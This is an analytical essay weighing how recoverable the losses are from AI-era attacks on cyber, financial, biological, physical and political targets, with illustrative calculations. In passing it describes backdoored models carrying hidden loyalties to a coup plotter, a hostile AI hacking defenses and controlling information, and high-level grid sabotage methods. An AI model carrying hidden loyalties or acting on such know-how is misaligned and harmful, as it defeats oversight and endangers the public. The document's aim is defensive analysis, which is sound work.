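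Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. If the defender patches every flaw she finds, the attacker can use 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws on average. If she patches only half of them, he can use 100 × p × (1 − 0.5p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender patches all she finds | Usable flaws if she patches half |
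|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

The middle column follows the path that Buterin and Lahav both describe, with a dangerous period before a safe one. In the last column, the safe period never arrives, however good the bug finders get. Buterin's endgame therefore depends on patching bugs as well as finding them.

Patching is lagging so far. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, 99 percent of the thousands of previously unknown flaws the model had found were still unpatched, Gordon Goldstein writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. Some delay was inevitable, since developers can't fix flaws they haven't heard of. But Goldstein also quotes Lucas Nelson, an investor in cybersecurity companies, as saying that repair "still moves at human speed" while AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws.

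AI can also write patches cheaply. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reported in August 2025 that AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at $152 per fix. Installing patches is often harder than writing them, especially on the old machines that run power and water systems.

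Withers argues that the transition could also be hard for defenders because the strongest AI is expensive to run. Defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while an attacker pays to run it only on the one they target. The Zero Energy prices make this less worrying for now. At $168 a run, a government could probe 10,000 small networks for $1.68 million, though real networks are often larger and someone would still have to fix what the AI found.

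The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also argues that AI offers attackers short-term opportunities but gives the long-term advantage to defenders, who have more to gain from automation. It claims that AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective. The Zero Energy test counts somewhat against the claim about effectiveness, because the models devised new techniques when they got stuck, but the test included no human defenders who might have stopped them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and doesn't predict whether AI will favor attackers or defenders.

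On balance, the evidence from 2026 supports Lahav about the next few years but does not settle whether Buterin is right about the endgame. For a funder concerned with irreversibility, the length of the transition matters more than how it ends, because medical records stolen in 2027 would remain exposed even if software became perfectly secure in 2035.

### The irreversible share

According to Withers, credible analyses put the global damage from cybercrime at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and probably more than $1 trillion with indirect costs such as security spending. These totals don't separate permanent losses from those that victims repaired, so any estimate of the irreversible share rests on assumptions.

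Suppose ordinary cyber and financial attacks cause $500 billion in losses a year, and 3 percent of that is irreversible, including deaths from hospital outages, leaked secrets that victims can't change, and savings that nobody refunds. Suppose also that a rare attack on many institutions at once would cost $10 trillion, and 30 percent of that would be irreversible because repair would come too late for many people and businesses. The irreversible share of expected losses then depends heavily on how likely the rare attack is.

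| Yearly chance of the rare attack | Expected total loss per year | Irreversible part | Irreversible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $510 billion | $18 billion | 3.5% |
| 1% | $600 billion | $45 billion | 7.5% |
| 5% | $1,000 billion | $165 billion | 16.5% |

If the irreversible part of ordinary losses could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, the range widens to about 2 to 20 percent. The share seems most likely to be below 10 percent, since the largest attacks so far did mostly repairable damage. But no attack of the rare kind has happened, so past cases can't rule out the top of the range.

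That uncertainty could reverse a funder's decision. The earlier example of two $100 million services assumed that 1 percent of the loss prevented by the cyber service was irreversible. The biological service then came first if the irreversibility weight exceeded about 7.5. If the irreversible share were 7.5 percent, the weight would have to exceed 16. Above a share of 12.5 percent, the cyber service would come first at any weight, because it would prevent more reversible loss and more irreversible loss.

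## Physical and political attacks

Hackers who reach the computers that run a power grid can sometimes damage the machinery as well. Operators can't restore a burned-out machine from a backup, so they have to wait for a new one to be built and delivered. Repairs after a physical attack can take anywhere from an afternoon to more than a lifetime, so this domain's rank depends heavily on which attacks a funder expects.

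Political attacks vary just as widely, from spreading a false rumor before an election to ending elections altogether. In the worst attacks, the attacker takes control of the people and institutions that would otherwise repair the damage.

### Repair times

In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. The attack did not break the grid, so engineers were able to restore power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

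A whole national grid takes longer to restart because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with stations that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric dams, use those to start others, and reconnect customers in small groups so that demand doesn't exceed supply. An accidental failure blacked out Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, and engineers had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning.

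Damaged equipment can add weeks to recovery from an attack. In April 2013, gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days.

Destroyed transformers can take years to replace. The largest weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build them to order. In 2025, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. The earlier example of a grid with 100 large transformers assumed factories could deliver two replacements a month from the start. If the first delivery took 128 weeks and an attack destroyed ten transformers once a year, the grid would lose 30 before any replacement arrived.

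A short outage can still cause permanent losses. During the winter storm of February 2021, millions of Texans lost power, some for several days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. A funder therefore has to count deaths during an outage separately from the grid's repair time.

Nuclear weapons cause the most lasting physical damage. The Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945, but the city had regained its prewar population by the end of the 1950s, with help from a country that was still largely functioning. After a large nuclear war, cities might get little outside help. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that soot from cities burned in a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to have that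 effect.

| Damage | What people must do | Approximate repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers opened, equipment intact | Close the breakers and restart power stations | Hours to days |
| Transformers damaged | Repair them on site | Weeks |
| Large transformers destroyed | Build and deliver new ones | Two to three years, less with spares |
| One city destroyed by a nuclear weapon | Rebuild it with outside help | A decade or more; never for the dead |
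| Large nuclear war | Survive years of poor harvests, then rebuild | Unknown |

Even a funder who puts nuclear war first may find few defenses to fund. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s set out to intercept incoming nuclear missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible despite heavy investment. A working shield could also be dangerous, because countries have avoided nuclear war partly through the threat of retaliation. The paper lists such a shield among the "superweapons" that might tempt a rival to strike before the shield was ready.

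### Patch lag

Software in power and water systems can stay unpatched for years or even decades, a delay that Hendrycks and colleagues call patch lag. Operators often can't install a patch because the system has to run without interruption. Sometimes nobody is writing patches because the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. In other cases, a new version wouldn't work with old equipment the plant still needs.

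An example with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. Suppose researchers publish 12 flaws a year in a web browser and 12 in a power company's control software. The browser's users install each patch after a week. The power company installs patches only when it shuts the plant for maintenance every two years, so a flaw stays open for a year on average. The number of open flaws at a typical moment is:

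open flaws = flaws published per year × average years until patched

The browser has 12 × 1/52, or about 0.2, open flaws, and the power company has 12 × 1 = 12. If AI helps people find flaws ten times as fast, the browser has about two and the power company has 120. To get back to 12, the company would have to patch about every ten weeks.

Delays in patching also weaken the case for optimism about cybersecurity. Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, especially in the systems that keep people alive. That prediction depends on patches, which may reach power and water systems last.

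An intruder who gets in through an old flaw can do physical damage because control software operates pumps, valves and breakers. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its breakers so that it reconnected out of step with the grid. Hendrycks and colleagues describe other possible attacks. Hackers could make huge numbers of digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers. They could also force sudden changes in load through the grid's control software. At a water plant, they could falsify sensor readings so that nobody noticed a dangerous mixture.

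*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't estimate how likely these attacks are to work. Grids have protective relays that disconnect equipment when the current gets too high, so a thermostat attack might cause a blackout of a few hours and leave the transformers intact. To destroy the transformers, the intruder might also have to disable the relays, many of which are themselves computers that need patches. Only governments and very skilled teams have managed attacks like Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to enable many more people to carry out such attacks. The AI model that completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment gives that expectation some support.

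Defenders can limit the damage without eliminating patch lag. Ukraine recovered within hours because its crews could still work the breakers by hand. Similarly, with a relay that no remote command can switch off, an attack that would otherwise destroy transformers would only trip them. Such measures might cost less than patching everything, and they also work against undiscovered flaws.

### Armed drones

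Drones have made precise physical attacks cheap. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and used them against air bases deep inside the country. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten warplanes, including bomber models that Russia no longer makes. An attacker could fly the same kind of drone into a large transformer.

Amodei worries about a swarm of millions or billions of autonomous drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. He acknowledges that today's drones are not fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might be possible. In his scenario, the lasting harm comes from the rule of whoever commands the drones, so it belongs mostly to the political domain.

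If physical attacks stay local and rare, they rank close to cyber attacks and well below biological ones, because neighboring regions can send crews and equipment. They rank above cyber attacks if attackers can destroy large transformers in many places faster than factories can replace them. If the physical domain includes nuclear war, it rivals biology in irreversible loss, though a private funder can probably do less about it.

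### How a seizure of power differs

Someone who seizes a government can block efforts to reverse the damage, which most attackers can't do. A ransomware gang has no authority over the hospital's technicians, and someone who releases a virus can't order scientists to stop working on a vaccine. The new ruler can dismiss the judges who would annul the seizure, command the soldiers who would remove him, and alter the records that would prove what he did. The country might still have ballot boxes and trained officials, but nobody with the power to call a free election.

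Lesser political attacks leave those institutions in place. A disinformation campaign might swing an election, but voters can remove that candidate at the next one if the winner allows a fair vote.

Amodei worries more about AI-assisted seizures of power than about destruction by small groups. He points out that current autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain point. AI systems might have no such limits. He fears four tools in particular: autonomous weapons, surveillance that can pick out dissenters from billions of conversations, propaganda tailored to each person, and expert advice on strategy. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies, including his own.

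He doesn't put a probability on any of this, so his comparison is a judgment about priorities, and funders can't use it to calculate the expected loss they need. He also has a commercial interest in part of his answer. He wants democracies to have the AI they need to outmatch autocracies, and Anthropic provides AI to American defense and intelligence agencies.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out more precisely how a small group could take power. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways:

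- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models. Governments and armies might then buy them, and the models might pass the loyalty on to the later models they help build.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan the coup, hack opponents or design weapons.

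They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. All three routes depend on AI that can replace a large part of a government's workforce or outperform its experts, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. The argument is therefore more informative about what a coup would require than about how soon one might happen.

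### How often countries recover

A seizure of power counts as a recoverable loss if countries usually get their institutions back in time. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy worldwide, has studied what happens after a country becomes substantially less democratic. Its researchers use the term "U-turn" for a decline that leads directly to a recovery.

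*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses Zambia as one of its main examples. President Michael Sata restricted free speech and public assembly before his death in 2014, and democracy continued to decline under his successor, Edgar Lungu. Lungu seemed secure by 2021, but the opposition mobilized and unexpectedly won that year's election, and many freedoms returned.

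*When autocratization is reversed* (2025) found that 52 percent of all declines in democracy since 1900 became U-turns, up from 48 percent in the study's first version. For the most recent 30 years, the share was 73 percent. The study counted 102 U-turns by 2023, and 90 percent of U-turns brought democracy back to at least its earlier level.

But these figures include autocracies that became harsher and then eased again. In a policy brief, V-Dem counted only the declines that began in democracies, and U-turns reversed 46 percent of them. Since 1994, 41 of the 49 such declines with a known outcome have led to autocracy, and about 54 percent of the countries that lost democracy later restored it.

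Successful reversals of democratic decline usually began within four to six years of its start, or about one electoral cycle. V-Dem found no country that had fully recovered its democracy after a decline lasting more than ten years, except possibly Bolivia, where the outcome was still unknown. The strongest would-be autocrats may be the ones who last ten years, so this doesn't prove that delay makes recovery impossible. It still gives a funder a reason to support political defenses that work early.

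The study also leaves out slow recoveries, because it counts a return to democracy as a U-turn only if it closely follows the decline. Nord and colleagues therefore exclude Ghana, which began to democratize in 1992 after a coup in 1981. They also classify the military regime in Chile and the Marcos dictatorship in the Philippines as lasting autocracies, though these ended after 17 and 14 years. A country that never made a U-turn may still regain its democracy, but this can't reverse the deaths that occurred under the regime.

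The main objection to the optimistic reading is that many recoveries don't last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about 82 percent kept their restored level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, only about one in ten have, and the two that did, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The paper's case counts don't quite match its percentages, but the mismatch is too small to explain the fall.

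A defeated leader can leave loyal officials and repressive laws behind. Restored governments also tend to keep the extra powers they inherit. Zambia's new president at first decriminalized criticism of the presidency, but his government later obstructed opposition parties and introduced intrusive cybercrime laws.

V-Dem's later findings support the warning. Its 2025 brief listed the United States among the countries that had recently stopped a decline before democracy broke down. But its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) put American democracy back at its 1965 level and used Zambia to show how fragile U-turns can be.

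Bianchi and colleagues show that restored democracies are unstable, but they don't show that dictatorships are permanent. If countries move back and forth between the two, autocracy doesn't last either. But each round may leave some lasting damage, so it is too generous to call many of these countries "recovered". The historical evidence suggests that a seizure of power is a serious loss that is often partly recoverable.

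### What automation might change

History may be a poor guide if AI removes the causes of past reversals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that it could. They note that regimes have ended because of forces such as foreign intervention, the aging and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favor new values. They contend that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of goals exactly and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years or more. This is a claim about what would be possible. Finnveden is also an author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works don't independently support each other.

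Their list can be combined with the causes that V-Dem found behind actual reversals.

| Past cause of reversal | How automation might remove it | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Mass protest | Robots fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse | AI systems that reject unlawful orders |
| Opposition coalitions and fair elections | Surveillance finds organizers before they can meet | Acting before the surveillance system is complete |
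| A ruler's mistake, such as calling a referendum he then loses | AI advisers predict the result | Advisers that are wrong, or that serve someone else |
| A ruler's death | AI systems continue his policies | A dispute over who controls the systems |
| Foreign pressure or intervention | One state's weapons outmatch all others | Rivals with comparable AI |

How permanent a regime becomes depends on how many of these causes remain. Suppose a regime has the same chance of ending each year, h. The chance that it survives for T years is then:

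chance of survival = (1 − h)ᵀ

The table applies this formula to three invented values of h.

| Yearly chance of ending | Still in power after 10 years | Still in power after 50 years | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 10 years |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 50 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 1,000 years |

Automation could therefore do great harm even if it protected a regime imperfectly. If it lowered a regime's yearly chance of ending from 10 percent to 2 percent, the average regime would last 50 years, longer than most of its adult victims have left to live. By the definition used here, the loss would be irreversible for them, though their grandchildren might recover. To ruin humanity's whole future, a regime would need a yearly chance of ending very close to zero, and probably control of every other country.

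Several obstacles could stop a ruler from getting that far. He would need human engineers, officers and suppliers until the automated forces were ready, and they could refuse to help before then. His AI systems might fail or turn against him, and other countries might intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state trying to gain sole control of the most powerful AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage its data centers, and that this threat could deter the attempt.

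Amodei replies that countermeasures will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. He fears that even then, several equally matched states might each repress their own people, who would have no such AI. Sabotage by a foreign rival might stop one country from dominating the world but do little for the citizens of either country. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-assisted takeover, partly because a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never create a clear moment to threaten retaliation.

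Where political attacks rank depends on this disagreement. If regimes keep ending about as often as they have since 1900, political attacks rank below the worst biological attacks and above most cyber attacks, because dictatorships kill and imprison people but countries often recover. If automated police and armies bring the yearly chance of reversal close to zero, a seizure of power ranks alongside extinction. Historical reversal rates cannot settle which case is more likely, because no ruler in that period had an automated army.

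### Who would own a political defense

Unlike a respirator, which protects whoever wears it, a service that watches for coups mainly protects whoever controls it, and that may be the person planning the coup. Suppose the foundation pays for an AI system that reads military orders and reports unlawful ones. If the president runs the system, he can use it to find disloyal officers. If an AI company runs it, the company learns a great deal about the army and could train the system not to report its allies.

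This has happened without AI in Poland. V-Dem considers independent courts one of the best protections against a loss of democracy. But as Bianchi and colleagues describe, after the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it filled Poland's Constitutional Tribunal with loyal judges. After the party lost power in 2023, the new government tried to make state media independent as part of restoring democracy, and the tribunal obstructed it.

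Amodei sees the same danger in giving democracies powerful AI, and compares them to an immune system that may turn against the body. His greatest fear is too few "fingers on the button," where a handful of people could direct a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons.

A funder can reduce the problem by limiting what the service may do. The service shouldn't act on its own alarms, because most of them would probably be false. Suppose a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a coup attempt each year, and the service detects 90 percent of attempts but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of years without one. Over 1,000 years, it would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 8 percent of its alarms would be real. If it could freeze the army's command system, it would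 usually take control of the army away from a lawful government, and anyone able to trigger a false alarm could use it to start a coup.

A service would be much harder to abuse if all it did was send its evidence to a court, the legislature and the opposition at the same time. No single owner could suppress the alarm, and people would still decide what to do about it. But this works only while those institutions are independent of one another. A foundation would have to set it up before a seizure of power, with the consent of a government that might see no need for it.

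## Putting the five domains in order

Nobody has measured irreversibility, likelihood and tractability in all five domains on a common scale, so the ratings below are judgments based on the evidence about each domain.

| Domain | Irreversible share of loss | Likelihood | Tractability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Low, probably under 10% | Ordinary attacks are constant; no attack has yet disabled a large share of institutions at once | High for finding and fixing flaws, lower for installing the fixes | Medium; low for the largest attacks |
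| Financial | Low, because banks can recall, refund or absorb most losses | Constant | High where payments can still be stopped | Medium |
| Biological | High for contagious pathogens, low for treatable ones | Low in any year, though AI may be raising it | Possibly high for masks and clean air, which few people have tested at scale | Low |
| Physical | Low for sabotage, very high for nuclear war | Sabotage is occasional; nuclear war is unlikely in any year | High for spare transformers and manual controls, low for nuclear war | Medium for sabotage, low for nuclear war |
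| Political | Medium so far; close to total if automated regimes never fall | High: 41 democratic declines have ended in autocracy since 1994 | Best in the first few years of a decline | Medium for the past, low for automated regimes |

Biology has the strongest case for first place among attacks that a small group could carry out, but its ratings are also the least certain. Low confidence is no reason to put a domain last. If an unchecked fact could change the order of two domains, a funder may do better to pay to have it checked. For example, testing whether power station workers can wear respirators properly for a whole shift would cost little compared with buying 30 million respirators.

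### How the criterion changes the order

The order depends on what the funder wants to minimize.

| Criterion | First | Second | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in recent years | Physical, because of wars | Political, because of repression | Cyber, biological and financial |
| Deaths in the worst case | Biological | Physical, because of nuclear war | Political, then cyber, then financial |
| Permanence | Biological | Political, which ties for first if automated regimes never fall | Physical without nuclear war, then cyber and financial |
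| Expected loss per year | Biological, or cyber and financial together | The other of these | Physical and political, which lack a comparable estimate |

Biology's rank changes the most. The best-known biological attack of this century, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, so a funder who goes by recent deaths would put biology near the bottom. It ranks first by deaths only if she includes possible deaths from attacks that have never happened.

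Ranking the domains by expected loss is hardest, because it requires a probability for those attacks and a dollar value for a life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the extinction risk from disease range from 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100 per century. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 128 to 1.6 million expected deaths a year, leaving out future generations and all smaller outbreaks. The earlier example assumed that ordinary cyber and financial attacks cost $500 billion a year. The last column below gives the extinction risk at which the expected loss in biology would equal that amount.

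| Value of a life | Biological loss per year, low estimate | Biological loss per year, high estimate | Extinction risk per century needed to match $500 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $13 million | $160 billion | 6.25% |
| $1 million | $128 million | $1.6 trillion | 0.625% |
| $10 million | $1.3 billion | $16 trillion | 0.0625% |

If a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, biology comes first when the risk of extinction is above about 1 in 1,600. At $100,000 a life, it comes second even at the high estimate. Two funders who agree on the facts could therefore rank the domains differently because they value a life differently. Counting future generations would move biology back up, as it did in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation.

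### What 272 experts thought

A funder without good data could ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

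The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and again assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

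These five risks had the highest average severity without extra efforts:

| Risk | Domains it covers | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without extra efforts | With extra efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | Several | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition among AI developers or states | None in particular | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and physical | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
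| Centralized power and unfairly shared benefits | Political | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | Partly political | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

When all the experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent and centralized power second with 23.5 percent.

The survey can't show whether biology should come before cyber, because it grouped malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons into one category. It also doesn't clearly rank that category above centralized power. Their average severity ratings differ by 0.02 points, and the margins of error around their estimated chances of catastrophe overlap widely. Different groups of experts also rated the two categories, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 80 in centralized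 power.

Saeri and colleagues asked about reversibility only indirectly, through the descriptions that defined the levels of harm, and only for some kinds of harm. An "authoritarian takeover" counted as severe, one level below catastrophic, while "authoritarian lock-in" counted as catastrophic, so permanence raised the rating. But the extinction of a species, which is permanent, counted only as severe, while a financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if everyone recovered from it.

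One expert thought cyberattacks already did more than a catastrophe's worth of economic damage every year, but that attacks by AI agents were "likely recoverable if we prepare." The expert compared them to earthquakes, after which people in vulnerable places learn to rebuild better. Someone with this view would give cyber a very high severity score but a low irreversible share.

The scale also set the threshold for catastrophe at either 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. In the calculation above, biology stayed below cyber at that value. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm may not be equivalent at each level, and suggest that the harm from authoritarian lock-in might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than 1 million.

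The experts also weren't asked how tractable each risk was. The extra efforts reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe by about 40 percent both for weapons and cyberattacks and for centralized power. These similar reductions don't show that the two risks are equally tractable, because the experts weren't told what the efforts would be or how much they would cost, and each may have imagined something different.

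The probabilities may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is reasonable evidence that specialists are about as worried by political attacks as by weapons, but weak evidence about where additional money should go.

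### Domains that depend on one another

All these orders treat the domains as separate, but a defense in one domain can fail because of an attack in another. Vitalik Buterin gives an example in his reply to the AI 2027 scenario. He argues that the biological defenses he proposes against a hostile AI could protect more than a small community only under three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, including defenses against disease and drones, and the hostile AI doesn't control all of them.
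- The AI can't hack every other country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
- The AI doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defense.

Biological defense therefore depends on the physical, political and cyber domains. Buterin thinks the condition about local control may or may not be met. Some countries already have local police forces while others have a strong national command, and governments could buy all their new security systems from one company or combine local and open-source technology.

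He is more hopeful than most people about the other two conditions. To prevent hacking, he would not only fix software but also have critical computer hardware made in a way that others could verify. To resist persuasion, he wants people to get their information from many different sources and to have an AI on their own devices that works only for them. He admits that giving everyone such an AI in time would be very hard. But if everything important happened within one election cycle, he thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who made the decisions.

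A funder can estimate what each condition is worth by multiplying probabilities. Suppose (the figures are invented) there is a 90 percent chance that physical security stays independent, a 50 percent chance that the attacker can't hack the defenses, a 90 percent chance that people are willing to defend themselves, and an 80 percent chance that the biological equipment works. The chance that the whole defense works is:

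0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.324, or about 32 percent

If the funder made the biological equipment perfect, the chance would rise to about 41 percent. If she instead made resisting hackers 70 percent likely, up from 50 percent, the chance would rise to about 45 percent. She would do more for biological defense by spending on cyber, unless the cyber improvement cost much more.

The multiplication assumes that the conditions fail independently. An AI that could hack every country's defenses might also be very persuasive, in which case fixing only the computers would help less than the calculation suggests.

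Some biological defenses, such as networks that read genetic sequences from wastewater, also depend on computers far more than others, such as respirators. The argument therefore supports protecting the computers in sequencing laboratories, vaccine factories and power stations much more than it supports cybersecurity in general. It is also weaker for attacks by people, because a lone terrorist with a pathogen probably couldn't take control of police forces or disable a continent's sensors.

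### Whether a strong domain can make up for a weak one

Buterin also made a more optimistic claim about the links between domains in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that society doesn't necessarily fail when attackers have the advantage in one domain, because domains that favor defenders can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it isn't clear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did 1,000 years ago.

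A reader commenting on *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), a page of interview highlights, objected that strong cyber defense doesn't seem to compensate for weak biological defense, or the reverse. The reader also thought nuclear weapons had plainly given attackers the advantage in physical warfare.

Both can be right, because they describe different attacks. Compensation works when an attacker has to get through several defenses in turn. An army with cannons could break a castle's walls, but it still had to reach the castle, feed its soldiers and hold what it took. Defenders who could no longer rely on walls could try to stop it at one of those other stages.

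Some biological attacks also have a cyber stage. Suppose a criminal can get dangerous DNA only by hacking a supplier's screening system. If he has a 50 percent chance of hacking it and then a 20 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, his overall chance is 10 percent. Computer security that cut the first chance to 10 percent would reduce his overall chance to 2 percent, and so would a biological measure that cut the second to 4 percent. The two defenses are substitutes, so the funder should buy whichever is cheaper.

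But if another supplier sells DNA without screening, the criminal can skip the hacking, and the extra computer security won't stop him. After he releases the pathogen, secure computers can help people detect it and organize a response, but they can't directly prevent infections.

### Attackers who choose the weakest domain

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that defenders cannot rely on their strong domains alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks building superhuman AI soon would probably cause human extinction. They consider a future in which governments regulate AI lightly and very capable systems eventually reach terrorists and other dangerous people. In their view, defensive technology could make that future safe only if it worked "in all relevant domains," meaning that it could block every weapon of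 mass destruction.

Barnett and Scher consider this "a very strong requirement" and doubt that anyone could meet it. They expect some new technologies, particularly biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to defend against. Countries can deter one another by threatening retaliation, but threats don't work on a suicide attacker, so defenders would have to be able to stop each weapon physically. Barnett and Scher would prefer governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

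If an attacker can use any domain and knows which is weakest, only the weakest defense matters. Suppose defenders stop 90 percent of attacks in four domains but only 40 percent in the fifth. The attacker chooses the fifth and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Raising one of the strong defenses to 99 percent doesn't change that rate, but raising the weak one to 60 percent cuts it to 40 percent. The funder should therefore spend on the weakest domain until it is as well defended as the next weakest, and then improve them together.

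If biology is the weakest domain, this rule puts biosecurity first because of that weakness, not because the damage is irreversible. The rule also has to account for the size of the damage. A terrorist might have a 90 percent chance of killing 100 people with a bomb and a 1 percent chance of killing a million with a pathogen. Bombs are harder to stop, but the pathogen would kill 10,000 people on average and the bomb 90. If better biological defense leads him to use a bomb instead, most of the expected harm disappears. When attackers can switch methods, that is a reason to block the routes to irreversible harm before the routes to recoverable harm.

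Few attackers can switch so freely. A ransomware gang wants money and is unlikely to turn to biological weapons when companies patch their computers. A hostile AI, or a state with many kinds of weapons, fits the description better. Barnett and Scher also ask what would make the world safe from every catastrophe, but a defense that falls short of that can still save many lives. They accept that defensive technology may avoid some risks, and suggest that strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials and equipment could help, though these would require much more government involvement.

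### A defense that helps another attacker

A defense against one enemy can also make another enemy more dangerous. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026), an essay on the blog The Course Correct, illustrates this with three imaginary countries. It measures the balance by the ratio defined earlier, so values above 1 favor defense.

Countryland is flat and exposed, and its rival Nationplace is mountainous. If Countryland invades, it has to spend 3 for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defense, a balance of 3. If Nationplace invades, it spends 1 for every 6 that Countryland spends, a balance of 1/6. Countryland has to spend more than Nationplace either way, but the gap is smaller if it attacks. Nationplace has the advantage either way, but gets more from its money by attacking. Both therefore have a reason to strike first. The essay expresses this by multiplying the two balances:

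3 × 1/6 = 1/2

Countryland then builds a wall along its borders, which raises the cost of invading it until the balance is 1. The product becomes 3 × 1 = 3, and both countries now do better by defending.

In the essay's example, a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. It has never used the weapon against Countryland, because the disease would spread back to its own people and it can't afford to protect them. The new wall would keep infected people inside Countryland, so Stateground can now attack with much less danger to itself. The combined balance between Stateground and Countryland becomes 1/50, or 0.02.

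To judge the whole system, the essay tentatively takes the geometric mean of the two combined balances, which is the square root of their product:

√(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24, or about 1 to 4

By this measure, the system with the wall favors attackers. But an ordinary average gives (3 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 1.51, which favors defenders. The essay treats the right way to combine balances as an open question, and mentions weighting each conflict by the harm it could do. That would suit a funder worried about irreversible harm better than either average, since Countryland might recover from an invasion but not from the plague.

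The example shows only that such a side effect is possible. A real wall probably wouldn't contain a contagious disease for long, so respirators are a more realistic case. A government that can protect its own population has less to fear from a pathogen it releases, so a large stockpile of respirators could deter attacks on a country while making it easier for that country to attack others. If its rivals had respirators too, it would have less to gain from an attack.

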